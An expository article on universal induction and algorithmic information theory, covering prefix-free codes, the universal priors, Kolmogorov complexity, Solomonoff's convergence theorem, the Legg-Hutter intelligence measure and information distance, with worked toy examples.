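# Universal induction and algorithmic priors over mind-states

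## How a universal machine assigns weights to programs

Universal induction is a mathematical theory of prediction that treats every computer program as a possible explanation of the data. It gives each program a starting weight that halves with every extra bit of length. These weights make up a universal prior, which assigns probabilities to every pattern a computer can produce before any data come in. The theory belongs to algorithmic information theory, the branch of computer science that measures the information in an object by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. Researchers have used the same weights to score the intelligence of agents, and the same measure of information to compare files. A smaller group has applied these tools to mind-states (complete descriptions of a mind at one moment) to work out which experiences an observer should expect, or how much one mind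 should count another's welfare.

Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, credit the central idea to three people who reached it independently: Ray Solomonoff in 1960 and 1964, Andrei Kolmogorov in 1965 and Gregory Chaitin in 1966. Solomonoff wanted a general method of inductive inference, and Kolmogorov wanted a measure of the information in a single object. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, notes that Solomonoff's presentation was not fully rigorous. Kolmogorov's student Leonid Levin made it rigorous in the early 1970s. According to *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010), Levin and Péter Gács in 1974 and Chaitin in 1975 introduced the variant of program length now in common use, in which every program marks its own end.

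### Programs that mark their own end

A Turing machine is an idealised computer. It has a control unit with finitely many internal states and some tapes of unlimited length, and a fixed table of rules determines which symbol it writes and which way it moves at each step. A universal Turing machine takes a description of any other Turing machine, followed by that machine's input, and does whatever that machine would have done. A Python interpreter with unlimited memory works in much the same way. The theory uses one chosen universal machine, the reference machine $U$, to measure all program lengths. A program is a finite string $p$ of zeros and ones, and $|p|$ is its length in bits.

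The string contains no third symbol to mark where a program stops, so when one program follows another, the boundary between them can be ambiguous. In Grünwald and Vitányi's example, a reader who receives 0000 cannot tell whether it is 00 followed by 00 or 0 followed by 000. A prefix-free code solves this problem because no codeword is the beginning of another, so a machine reading from left to right can recognize the last bit of each codeword. One simple way to build such a code is to write as many ones as the string has bits, then a zero, then the string itself, which turns 0110 into 111100110. This encodes an $n$-bit string in $2n + 1$ bits. A shorter code applies this method only to the length of the string, written in binary, and then copies the string unchanged, for a total of about $n + 2\log n + 1$ bits (all logarithms here are to base 2). For a string of 1,000 bits, the first method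 takes 2,001 bits and the second about 1,020.

Prefix-free programs have a further property that the whole theory leans on. Give each program $p$ the weight $2^{-|p|}$. The Kraft inequality guarantees that the weights of any prefix-free set add up to no more than one:

$$\sum_p 2^{-|p|} \le 1.$$

The proof is geometric. Each string $p$ stands for the numbers between 0 and 1 whose binary expansion begins with $p$. The string 0 stands for the left half of the interval, 10 for the third quarter, 110 for the next eighth, and any string $p$ for a piece of length $2^{-|p|}$. Two pieces overlap only if one string begins with the other, so the pieces for a prefix-free set are separate and their lengths cannot total more than one. Gács (2021) also proves the converse in *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness*. Given any list of lengths that satisfies the inequality, one can put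 the lengths in increasing order, cut pieces of the corresponding sizes off the left end of the interval, and read off a prefix-free code with exactly those lengths.

Without the restriction, the weights could not serve as probabilities. Vitányi (2012), in *Conditional Kolmogorov Complexity and Universal Probability*, points out that their sum over all halting programs of an ordinary universal machine is infinite. Suppose the machine has a $c$-bit command meaning "print everything after this". For every $n$, there are $2^n$ programs that consist of this command and $n$ further bits, and their weights add up to $2^{-c}$. Each value of $n$ adds this same amount, so the total is infinite.

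### The prior m, on a machine with four programs

The weight $2^{-|p|}$ is also a probability in the plainest sense. Flip a fair coin for each bit that the machine asks for, and $2^{-|p|}$ is the chance that the flips spell out $p$. The discrete universal prior of a string $x$ is the chance that a machine running on coin flips outputs $x$ and halts:

$$m(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x} 2^{-|p|}.$$

A toy machine with only four programs shows how the sum works. It is nowhere near universal, but the arithmetic is the same.

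| Program | Chance of flipping it | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0000 |
| 10 | 1/4 | 1111 |
| 110 | 1/8 | 0101 |
| 111 | 1/8 | 0000 |

Two programs output 0000, so $m(0000) = 1/2 + 1/8 = 5/8$. Similarly, $m(1111) = 1/4$ and $m(0101) = 1/8$, and every other string has weight 0. The short program supplies four fifths of the weight of 0000, and the longer one supplies the rest. Longer programs would supply a larger share if many of them output 0000.

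Programs on a real universal machine are hundreds or thousands of bits long, and small differences in length produce large ratios in weight. A 100-bit program has $2^{20} = 1{,}048{,}576$ times the weight of a 120-bit program, though the 20-bit difference is less than three characters of ordinary computer text.

*Algorithmic probability* (Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi, 2007) illustrates this with a string of one hundred ones. If a fair coin determined each bit of the string, its probability would be $2^{-100}$, roughly $10^{-30}$, the same as any other string of that length. Yet nobody would attribute a hundred ones to a fair coin. The universal prior fits this intuition because the coin flips determine the bits of the program instead, and a short program can print a hundred ones. The gap between patterned and patternless strings widens with length. A program that prints ten thousand ones needs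 about 14 bits to name the number 10,000, a few more to mark where the number ends, and a fixed overhead for the loop, whereas a program that prints ten thousand patternless bits must be about as long as the string itself.

### Where the missing probability goes

The toy machine's four programs cover all possible sequences of coin flips, and each program halts, so $m$ adds up to exactly one. If program 111 ran forever instead, $m(0000)$ would fall to 1/2 and the total to 7/8, and the missing 1/8 would belong to no string. Every universal machine has programs that never halt. Mathematicians therefore call $m$ a semimeasure, meaning that its values are non-negative and add up to at most one, rather than exactly one as in a proper probability distribution. The total of $m$ over all strings is the chance that a random program halts. Chaitin named this number $\Omega$, and its first $n$ bits are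 enough to decide whether each program of up to $n$ bits halts.

Prediction calls for a second prior. The probability $m(x)$ concerns a machine that outputs $x$ and stops, whereas someone who has watched a sequence so far wants the probability that the output *begins* with $x$, whatever comes later. The usual setting for this is a monotone machine. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, define it as a Turing machine that can only move forward along its input tape and its output tape, so that it never rereads an input bit and never takes back an output bit. Let a universal machine of this kind run on coin flips. The continuous universal prior is

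$$M(x) = \text{the probability that the output begins with } x,$$

or, as a sum, the total of $2^{-|p|}$ over the minimal programs for $x$. A program $p$ is minimal for $x$ if the machine has read exactly $p$ at the moment when it writes the last bit of $x$. On the toy machine (in its first version) three programs have outputs that begin with 0, so $M(0) = 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/8 = 3/4$, while $M(00) = 5/8$ and $M(01) = 1/8$. Solomonoff induction predicts by taking ratios of such numbers.

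The two priors can differ greatly on the same string, such as a run of $n$ zeros. A short program that prints zeros forever contributes the same weight to $M$ for every $n$. It contributes nothing to $m$ because it never halts, and any program that does contribute must encode when to stop. As $n$ grows, $m$ therefore approaches zero, while $M$ stays above a positive constant.

$M$ loses probability as well, this time along the way. For a proper measure the two possible next bits share out everything: the probability of $x$ equals the probability of $x$ followed by 0 plus that of $x$ followed by 1. For $M$ there is only an inequality,

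$$M(x0) + M(x1) \le M(x),$$

because some programs write $x$ and then never write another bit. In Sterkenburg's phrase, measure "gets lost". The toy machine is an extreme case: $M(0000) = 5/8$, but both continuations have probability zero.

The meaning of the loss is disputed. Leon Lang, in *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, compares it to the possibility that the universe ends at any moment. Sterkenburg asks why, if a sequence of bits can encode anything, it should not also encode the end of the universe. He sees the loss primarily as a formal necessity. The theory needs a list that an algorithm can generate, and no algorithm can list all the computable probability measures, but one can list all the semimeasures that a computer can approximate from below. Solomonoff proposed rescaling $M$ into a proper measure, but the rescaled version is harder to approximate.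 Successive estimates still converge, but nobody can tell whether the next one will be higher or lower.

### Kolmogorov complexity and the choice of machine

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$ is the length of its shortest program on the reference machine:

$$K(x) = \min\{|p| : U(p) = x\}.$$

On the toy machine, $K(0000) = 1$, $K(1111) = 2$ and $K(0101) = 3$. On a universal machine, a string of $n$ bits never needs a program much longer than $n$ bits, because a program can always contain the string literally. With the self-delimiting code, the bound is $n + 2\log n$ plus a constant. Most strings cannot be compressed much, because there are far fewer short programs than strings. Fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself. The binary digits of $\pi$ are among the exceptions, since a program for the first $n$ digits needs only a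 fixed generating procedure and a specification of $n$.

The definition mentions a particular machine, and a different machine would give different numbers. The invariance theorem bounds the difference. For any two universal machines $U$ and $V$ there is a constant $c$ such that, for every string $x$,

$$|K_U(x) - K_V(x)| \le c.$$

The lengths of the shortest programs for a string $x$ on two universal machines differ by at most a fixed number of bits, because each machine can run an interpreter for the other. Grünwald and Vitányi give the example of LISP and Java. Putting a Java interpreter written in LISP in front of the shortest Java program for $x$ produces a LISP program for $x$. The interpreter's length does not depend on $x$, and the same method works in the other direction. The difference hardly matters for very long strings, but it may matter a great deal for a particular string.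 Gács notes that, in the older version of complexity without self-delimiting programs, for any chosen string there is an optimal machine that gives it complexity zero.

### Why no program can compute K

$K$ is exactly defined, but no algorithm computes it. The proof adapts an old puzzle about "the least number that cannot be defined in less than 100 words", a phrase that itself seems to define the number in about a dozen words. If a program could compute $K$, we could use it to build a search program that takes a number $t$, goes through all strings in order, and outputs the first one whose complexity is at least $t$. This search program would consist of a fixed part of $c$ bits and the number $t$, which takes at most about $2\log t$ bits. These $c + 2\log t$ bits would therefore produce a string that by construction needs at least $t$ bits. With $c = 1{,}000$ and $t = 2{,}000$, a program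 of about 1,022 bits would output a string that no program shorter than 2,000 bits can output. The same contradiction arises for every $c$ once $t$ is large enough, so no program can compute $K$.

$K(x)$ can still be approximated from above by running all programs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and recording the length of the shortest one so far that has output $x$. This length eventually falls to $K(x)$, but in general nobody can know when it has, since a shorter program may still be running. Computable lower bounds are much weaker. Gács proves that any computable function that always stays below the complexity is bounded by a constant. Proofs are also limited. A sound system of axioms that takes $f$ bits to describe cannot prove that any particular string has complexity far above $f$. If it could, a short program could search through the proofs until it found such a string and print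 it.

The priors can be approximated in the same way, but from below. Whenever a program halts with output $x$, we add its weight to a running estimate of $m(x)$. The estimate never decreases and converges to the true value, so $m$ is lower semicomputable, as is $M$. Both of the theorems that follow depend on this property.

### Dominance and the coding theorem

Dominance is the property that makes the prior deserve the word "universal". Take any other semimeasure $\nu$ that a computer can approximate from below. It may be a fair coin, a biased coin, a weather model with random noise, or a theory that predicts one exact sequence. Then a positive constant $c_\nu$ exists such that

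$$M(x) \ge c_\nu \cdot \nu(x) \quad \text{for every string } x.$$

So the universal prior $M$ always gives a string at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the rival $\nu$ gives it, however long the string is. Troiani and Murfet state the constant explicitly. If $\nu$ comes from a monotone machine $T$ with a code of $\ell$ bits, then $c_\nu = 2^{-\ell}$. To prove this, they note that the first coin flips spell the code of $T$ with probability $2^{-\ell}$. The universal machine then behaves exactly like $T$ on fresh random bits, so it outputs a string beginning with $x$ with probability $\nu(x)$. For a weather model with a code of 300 bits, the factor is $2^{-300}$, which is tiny but does not shrink as the record grows. In bits, $-\log M(x)$ exceeds $-\log \nu(x)$ by at most 300, whether the record covers ten days or ten thousand years. The discrete prior $m$ has the same property.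 Hutter and colleagues give its constant as $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program that approximates $\nu$ from below.

Programs in the sum for $M$ thus fall into two sorts. Some compute $x$ outright. Others contain the code of a probabilistic process and use the remaining bits as its random input. Troiani and Murfet, who draw this distinction, use the second sort to show how much a single dominance argument can cover. Their machine starts with a family of statistical models, draws the parameters at random in ever finer steps, and generates data as it goes. The probability that it produces a given data set is within a factor of about 5.2 of the Bayesian average over the family. $M$ therefore does nearly as well as the average over any such family, apart from a fixed penalty for describing the family, provided the models vary smoothly and rule out no outcome.

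Another way to build a dominant prior, which goes back to Levin, is to list all the semimeasures that a computer can approximate from below and add them up with positive weights. Many programs that appear to approximate a semimeasure will at some stage push the total above one. Vitányi's construction therefore checks every update and freezes a program's values when the next step would break this limit, which leaves the sound programs unchanged. The weighted sum is also a semimeasure that a computer can approximate from below, so it belongs to the class it dominates.

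The coding theorem connects the prior to complexity. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) has it as a pair of bounds: the ratio of $m(x)$ to $2^{-K(x)}$ never falls below one positive constant and never rises above another, and both constants depend on the machine alone. In logarithms the two bounds become a single line:

$$K(x) = -\log m(x) + O(1).$$

Here $O(1)$ stands for an error that stays below some fixed number of bits for all strings. A string therefore has a high prior probability exactly when it has a short program. The lower bound holds because the shortest program contributes one of the terms of the sum. On the toy machine, for example, $m(0000) = 5/8$, which is at least $2^{-1}$.

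The upper bound is the surprising half. A string might owe its weight to a swarm of long programs and have no short one. Suppose that a million programs of 120 bits all output $x$. Together they weigh about as much as one program of 100 bits, but why should a program of roughly 100 bits exist? Levin's answer, which Vitányi writes out in full, is a way to manufacture one:

1. Run all programs in parallel and keep the rising estimate of $m(x)$ for every string $x$.
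2. Each time the estimate for some $x$ reaches a higher power of one half, $2^{-k}$, cut the next free piece of length $2^{-k}/2$ off the unit interval and label it with $x$.
3. Inside each piece, find the largest interval that corresponds to a single binary string $p$, as in the picture behind the Kraft inequality, and let $p$ be a codeword for $x$.

The powers of one half that $x$ reaches add up to at most $2m(x)$, and each piece is half as long as its power, so the pieces for $x$ have a total length of at most $m(x)$. The values of $m$ sum to at most one, so all the pieces fit. The largest piece for $x$ measures at least a quarter of $m(x)$ and the binary interval inside it at least an eighth, so $x$ has a codeword of at most $-\log m(x) + 3$ bits. Anyone who repeats the procedure can decode it. The reference machine can imitate this decoder with a constant number of extra bits, so the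 million long programs guarantee a program of 100 bits plus that constant.

Step 1 works because a computer can check whether a program has output a given finite string. Lang warns that the theorem probably fails where no such check is possible, for instance when the object is a function or a probabilistic law of nature. No algorithm can decide in general whether two programs compute the same function, so a hypothesis could get a large weight from many long programs without having a short description. Mind-states are finite strings by definition, so the theorem covers them, but it does not automatically cover theories about the universe that contains them. The theorem also fails in this exact form for $M$, because the gap between $-\log M(x)$ and the length of the shortest program whose output begins with $x$ can grow as $x$ gets longer, though it is at most of the order of the logarithm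 of the length of $x$.

### Complexity given another string

The conditional complexity $K(b\mid a)$ is the length of the shortest program that outputs $b$ when the machine can read $a$ from an extra tape, whose contents don't count toward the program's length. If $b$ is $a$ written backwards, $K(b\mid a)$ is a small constant, however complex the two strings are. The measure is not symmetric. If $a$ is 1,000 patternless bits and $b$ is its first half, $K(b\mid a)$ is only the few bits needed for the instruction "copy the first half", while $K(a\mid b)$ is about 500 bits.

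The prior has a conditional version, $m(b\mid a)$, which is the probability that the machine outputs $b$ when it runs on coin flips with $a$ on the extra tape. Vitányi proves the corresponding coding theorem, $-\log m(b\mid a) = K(b\mid a) + O(1)$. He also shows that no such theorem holds if the conditional probability is defined as in probability textbooks, as the ratio of $m(a,b)$ to the total of $m(a,z)$ over all strings $z$.

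The chain rule shows where the two part company. Write $K(a,b)$ for the length of the shortest program that outputs the pair, and $a^*$ for the shortest program for $a$ (the first to halt, if there are several). Then

$$K(a,b) = K(a) + K(b\mid a^*) + O(1).$$

The inequality $K(a,b) \le K(a) + K(b\mid a^*) + O(1)$ is easy to prove. A program for the pair can consist of a fixed instruction to output both results, then $a^*$, then the shortest program that turns $a^*$ into $b$. The machine can separate the two programs because it can tell where each one ends. Gács proved the reverse inequality in 1974, showing that no program for the pair is shorter than this by more than a constant. His result follows from the coding theorems. The sum of $m(a,b)$ over all $b$ is at most a constant times $2^{-K(a)}$, so multiplying each $m(a,b)$ by $2^{K(a)}$ gives, up to a constant, a semimeasure over $b$.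 The conditional prior dominates this semimeasure, so $K(b\mid a^*) \le K(a,b) - K(a) + O(1)$.

The chain rule uses $a^*$ instead of $a$ because multiplying by $2^{K(a)}$ requires the number $K(a)$. Running $a^*$ gives $a$, and counting its bits gives $K(a)$. Conversely, $a^*$ can be recovered from $a$ and $K(a)$ by running all programs of length $K(a)$ in parallel until one outputs $a$. Because $K$ is uncomputable, $a$ alone does not yield $K(a)$. The number must be supplied separately, which takes about $\log|a|$ bits because $K(a)$ is at most roughly $|a|$. With $a$ in the condition, the chain rule therefore holds only up to a logarithmic term. No better proof can remove this term, because Gács showed that strings of every length exist for which the gap is of that order.

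The chain rule also gives a measure of what two strings have in common. Their mutual algorithmic information is the number of bits that one saves on $b$ by having the shortest program for $a$:

$$I(a:b) = K(b) - K(b\mid a^*) = K(a) + K(b) - K(a,b) + O(1).$$

The right-hand side treats $a$ and $b$ alike, so $a$ contains as much information about $b$ as $b$ does about $a$. If two patternless 1,000-bit strings share only their first 600 bits, each has a complexity of about 1,000 bits, the pair has a complexity of about 1,400, and their mutual information is about 600. Some definitions condition on plain $a$, and the symmetry then also holds only up to a logarithmic term.

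For long strings, such a logarithmic term is tiny compared with the complexities, but it matters once complexities are converted to weights. If $a$ has a million bits, $\log|a|$ is about 20, and a 20-bit difference in complexity changes a weight by a factor of about a million. Anyone who weights one mind-state by its complexity given another therefore has to choose whether to condition on $a$ or $a^*$.

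## What universal induction, intelligence and similarity measures share

Solomonoff induction predicts the next bit of a sequence, the Legg-Hutter measure gives an agent a single intelligence score, and the normalised information distance compares two strings. All three turn program lengths into numbers, and proposals for weighting mind-states borrow from each of them. Some of their properties come from the weights $2^{-K}$ and carry over to any use of them, while others depend on how the weights are then used, above all on whether data can correct them.

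### Prediction as a ratio

After the string $x$, Solomonoff induction gives the next bit $b$ the probability

$$M(b\mid x) = \frac{M(xb)}{M(x)}.$$

On the four-program machine of the previous section, $M(0) = 3/4$, $M(00) = 5/8$ and $M(01) = 1/8$. After a first 0, the predicted probability is therefore 5/6 for another 0 and 1/6 for a 1. The first 0 rules out the program that prints 1111, while the other three keep their original relative weights. In this form of the theory, learning consists only of eliminating programs that don't match the data, without changing the relative weights of the rest.

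Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, also present the predictor as a weighted average over hypotheses:

$$\xi(x) = \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x).$$

This is Levin's sum of semimeasures from the previous section, with $2^{-K(\nu)}$ as the weight of each hypothesis $\nu$. Since these hypotheses can be probabilistic, data shift weight between them gradually. After $x$, the weight of $\nu$ is

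$$w_\nu(x) = \frac{2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(x)}{\xi(x)},$$

and the prediction is the average of $\nu(b\mid x)$ under these new weights. Suppose that the hypothesis "fair coin" takes 10 bits and "always 1" takes 20. The coin starts with $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ times the weight of its rival. Every observed 1 halves its lead, because the coin gave that bit a probability of 1/2 and the rival gave it 1. After ten ones they are level, and after twenty the rule "always 1" leads by 1,024 to one. One bit of evidence cancels one bit of program length.

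The two forms agree up to a constant factor, even though the programs behind $M$ involve no chance once their bits are fixed. Rathmanner and Hutter explain this by saying that every probabilistic hypothesis is a blend of deterministic ones. For example, someone who knows that one door hides a cat and the other a dog, and is 60% confident about which is which, gives a probability of 0.6 although neither possibility is random. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) describes the relation more precisely. The universal mixtures and the priors of universal machines form the same class, but some dominant semimeasures outside it have the same optimality properties.

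Rathmanner and Hutter also use the first form to justify Occam's razor. If all programs of some large length $\ell$ are equally probable, a program that needs only $k$ bits appears $2^{\ell-k}$ times, once for each way of padding it. Its total probability is therefore $2^{-k}$, so indifference between programs of equal length favours those that need fewer bits. The argument depends on the programming language, because a different language would distribute the same uniform probability differently over possible worlds.

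### Why the total error is finite

Solomonoff published the central theorem in 1978. Suppose that a computable process $\mu$, which may be random, generates the sequence. At each step, take the difference between the predicted and the true probability of each possible next bit, square it, and add the results. The expected total over all steps, without end, satisfies

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{b}\big(M(b\mid x_{<t}) - \mu(b\mid x_{<t})\big)^2\Big] \le K(\mu)\ln 2 + O(1).$$

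Here $x_{<t}$ is the sequence before step $t$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the sequences that $\mu$ generates. The right-hand side does not grow with time, so the errors must shrink towards zero. Dominance does most of the work in the proof:

1. By dominance, $M(x)$ is at least $2^{-K(\mu)}\mu(x)$, up to a constant factor. So $\ln\big(\mu(x)/M(x)\big)$ never exceeds $K(\mu)\ln 2 + O(1)$, however long $x$ is.
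2. Each of the two probabilities is a product of next-bit predictions. The logarithm of their ratio is therefore a sum with one term per step, $\ln\big(\mu(x_t\mid x_{<t})/M(x_t\mid x_{<t})\big)$.
3. Averaged over the sequences that $\mu$ generates, each term becomes a Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. It is never negative, so the terms cannot cancel, and their total stays under the ceiling from step 1.
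4. The divergence at each step is at least as large as the summed squared differences at that step. The same ceiling therefore holds for the squared error.

For a weather process with a 300-bit program, the ceiling is $300 \ln 2 \approx 208$, plus the constant. Each step at which $M$'s probability for each possible bit is off by at least 0.1 adds at least 0.02 to the total, so the expected number of such steps is at most about 10,400, however long the record is. If the process is deterministic, $M(x)$ can never fall much below $2^{-300}$. Since $M(x)$ more than halves whenever $M$ assigns the actual next bit a probability below 1/2, this can happen only about 300 times.

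A similar bound applies to decisions when each wrong prediction incurs a loss between 0 and 1. One decision-maker minimises expected loss under the mixture $\xi$, and another knows the true process $\mu$. The square roots of their total expected losses differ by at most $\sqrt{2\ln(1/w_\mu)}$, where $w_\mu$ is the starting weight of $\mu$. With $w_\mu = 2^{-300}$ the bound is about 20, so if the informed decision-maker's total expected loss is 1,000,000, the other's is at most about 4% higher.

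The theorem limits the sum of the errors but allows strange behaviour at single steps. After $n$ ones in a row, $M$ predicts a zero with probability $2^{-K(n)}$, up to a constant factor. This probability rises whenever $n$ has a short description, so a zero is more probable after 1,000,000 ones than after 982,093. Rathmanner and Hutter accept this. They reply that the probability is almost negligible in either case, and that an observer who is unsure of the exact count will average out the peaks.

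*Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (2026) extends the theory to sequences in which only some of the bits matter. In online classification, for instance, a learner sees an item and then predicts its label, and the labels can follow a computable rule even if the items follow no rule. The paper derives convergence rates for such patterns. It also relates a maximal semimeasure to the pretraining of language models, which selects parameters $\theta$ to minimise $\log(1/P_\theta(x))$ on the training text $x$. Dominance bounds the same quantity.

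*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) needs only step 1. It measures a predictor by its log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the predictor gave the data, so dominance bounds the extra loss directly. The bound holds for every individual sequence, including one an adversary picks, without any assumption about a true process.

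They object that the "constants" in the classical result become large when the rival is a specialised method that exploits background information. A bound of a billion bits, for example, is finite but of little use. They therefore give the reference machine a second tape $q$ containing everything the observer can look up, and measure programs by the bits they need in addition to $q$. With the text of *Hamlet* on the tape, a program can point to the play instead of spelling it out. They then prove that a rival with code $p$ can beat the universal predictor on the data $x$ by at most the mutual information between $p$ and $x$ given $q$, up to a constant. This bound can be far tighter than one based on the length of $p$. For example, a randomised algorithm with an endless supply of random bits has infinite complexity, but the mutual information is small if neither its code nor those bits are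 tailored to the data.

### Scoring an agent in every computable environment

A predictor only watches. An agent also acts, and its actions affect what it sees next. Legg and Hutter (2006), in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, reviewed how psychologists define intelligence and settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They developed the idea at length in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). Their score for an agent $\pi$ is

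$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu\in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

The agent $\pi$ is a rule that gives the probability of each action, based on the whole history of observations, rewards and earlier actions. The environment $\mu$ is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation and reward, based on the same history. $V^\pi_\mu$ is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. The set $E$ contains every environment whose probabilities are computable and whose total reward never exceeds 1. These environments can be random, because the probabilities of coin flips are computable even though the results are not.

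Under Legg and Hutter's cap of 1 on total reward, each environment's rewards already include a weighting of early against late turns. Comparing agents requires such a weighting because their ranking can change over time. Suppose that one agent quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn, while another explores for 80 turns at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1.0 per turn. After 100 turns the first is ahead by about 90 to 36, but after 1,000 turns the second leads by 936 to 900. The usual method is to discount future rewards at a fixed rate, but a rate of 0.95 per turn gives an agent a horizon of about 20 turns, and some tasks need longer.

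A small example shows how strongly the factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ affects the result. Take three environments, with complexities of 2, 4 and 10 bits.

| Environment | Weight | Agent A earns | Agent B earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits | 1/4 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 bits | 1/16 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 bits | 1/1,024 | 0 | 1 |
| Score | | 0.25 | about 0.063 |

Agent A succeeds in one of the three environments but scores nearly four times as much as agent B, which succeeds in two. The 10-bit environment contributes only about 1.5% of B's score. A third agent that earned 26% of the available reward in the 2-bit environment and nothing elsewhere would score 0.065, still more than B.

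Legg and Hutter see this as a strength of the measure. The chess computer Deep Blue performs very well in one fairly complex environment but fails in trivial ones. They rank it below a program that only records which reward followed which action, because that program can exploit simple regularities in almost any environment. They also distinguish an environment's complexity from its difficulty. A very complex environment is still as easy as possible if it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does.

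The link with induction is exact. Because expected reward is linear in the environment's probabilities, the weighted sum of the agent's values equals its value in the weighted sum of the environments:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = V^{\pi}_{\xi}, \qquad \xi = \sum_{\mu\in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\mu.$$

The score is thus the agent's expected reward in the universal mixture, generalised to environments that respond to actions. AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter introduced in 2000, starts from this mixture, updates it on everything it observes, and always chooses the action with the highest expected future reward. AIXI cannot be run on any computer, but no agent has a higher $\Upsilon$ on the same reference machine.

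The probability that $M$ loses along the way is a problem for such an agent, which needs the expected reward of histories that may stop. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proves that a semimeasure with a total weight of one at the start determines a unique proper probability measure on finite and infinite sequences. The probability that goes missing after $x$ becomes the probability that the sequence ends at $x$. On the toy machine, the sequence reaches 0000 with probability 5/8, and all of that becomes the probability that it ends there. The expected reward can then include histories that end as well as those that continue forever.

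Recent work uses the measure mostly as a reference point. Inspired by the Legg-Hutter score, *From AGI to ASI* (2026) places general intelligence and superintelligence on a continuum that ends with AIXI, so it doesn't need to define a sharp threshold for either. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) treats every form of intelligence as a way of generating new examples of a concept from given ones. Legg-Hutter intelligence is then the special case in which the examples are sequences of behaviour, the concept is "behaviour that earns the most reward here", and the reward signal measures how close the agent has come.

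Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, objects to the bias towards simple environments. He points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, yet an agent's performance in the rest almost completely determines its score. A single environment above 100 bits can indeed add very little, at most $2^{-101}$, or about $4 \times 10^{-31}$. But there are so many of these environments that their joint weight is much larger. For example, $2^n$ environments can differ only in a string of $n$ bits that each contains literally. By the self-delimiting code of the previous section, each needs at most about $n + 2\log n + 1$ bits plus some fixed overhead $c$, so their joint weight is at least about $2^{-c}/(2n^2)$. Adding up all lengths above 100 gives about $2^{-c}/200$. With an overhead of 20 bits, this is roughly one part in 200 million, which is small but some $10^{22}$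 times the weight of a single 101-bit environment.

*Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2008) shows that, for any margin $\varepsilon$, however small, a finite number of environments determines all but $\varepsilon$ of an agent's score. The cut-off depends on the machine and the margin, and need not be near 100 bits.

Alexander's alternative is an election in which environments vote on which of two agents is better. He counts the votes with a free ultrafilter, which determines which infinite sets of voters form a winning bloc. This lets him prove some general theorems about comparing agents, but nobody can write down a concrete example of such an ultrafilter.

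### Distance between two strings

The conditional complexity $K(b\mid a)$ measures how many bits it takes to get from string $a$ to string $b$, but it does not work as a distance because it depends on the direction. For example, a tiny program produces the empty string from any string, so in that direction the empty string would be close to every string.

Bennett, Gács and colleagues (2010), in *Information Distance*, instead take the length of the shortest program that does both jobs, computing $b$ from $a$ and $a$ from $b$. One might expect this program to need the bits for both directions. Suppose, however, that $a$ and $b$ are unrelated patternless strings of $n$ bits, and let the program contain a string with a 1 wherever they differ and a 0 wherever they agree. Flipping the marked bits of $a$ gives $b$, and flipping the same bits of $b$ gives $a$. About $n$ bits therefore do the work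 of $2n$. Bennett and colleagues prove that such an overlap is always possible, up to a logarithmic term. The information distance is

$$E(a,b) = \max\{K(a\mid b),\, K(b\mid a)\}$$

to that precision. The result concerns only the length of the program and ignores its running time, so it does not conflict with functions that are easy to compute and very slow to reverse.

In *Precise Expression for the Algorithmic Information Distance*, Bauwens (2020) proves a conjecture of Bennett and colleagues that the formula's logarithmic error term cannot be reduced to a constant in general. For strings of equal length, though, a constant is enough when the distance is at least logarithmic in the length.

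The maximum is a natural choice, but Bennett and colleagues also consider the sum $K(a\mid b) + K(b\mid a)$, which corresponds to the number of bits a machine must irreversibly use up or erase when it does not keep the program. The sum lies between one and two times the maximum, up to logarithmic terms. A factor of two is acceptable for a distance, but it matters when distances are turned into weights. If both conditional complexities are 100 bits, the maximum gives a weight of $2^{-100}$ and the sum gives $2^{-200}$.

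The distance is universal within a broad class. Li, Chen and colleagues, in *The Similarity Metric*, call a symmetric distance $D$ admissible if a computer can approximate it from above and if $D(a,b)$ is always the length of a prefix-free program that converts each string into the other. The Kraft inequality then limits how many strings can be near $a$:

$$\sum_b 2^{-D(a,b)} \le 1.$$

This condition rules out useless distances, such as one that puts every pair of different strings 1/2 apart. The theorem is that for every admissible $D$ there is a constant such that

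$$E(a,b) \le D(a,b) + O(1) \quad\text{for all } a \text{ and } b.$$

This again follows from dominance. For a fixed $a$, the numbers $2^{-D(a,b)}$ form a semimeasure over $b$ that a computer can approximate from below. The conditional universal prior $m(b\mid a)$ dominates it, so by the coding theorem $K(b\mid a)$ exceeds $D(a,b)$ by at most a constant. Since $D$ is symmetric, the same bound holds for $K(a\mid b)$.

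The Hamming distance, for example, is the number of positions at which two strings of equal length differ. Listing the positions to flip turns it into an admissible distance. If two strings of a million bits differ in 1,000 places, the list takes about 20,000 bits, so the information distance between them is at most about 20,000 bits plus a constant. It is much less if the 1,000 places follow a pattern.

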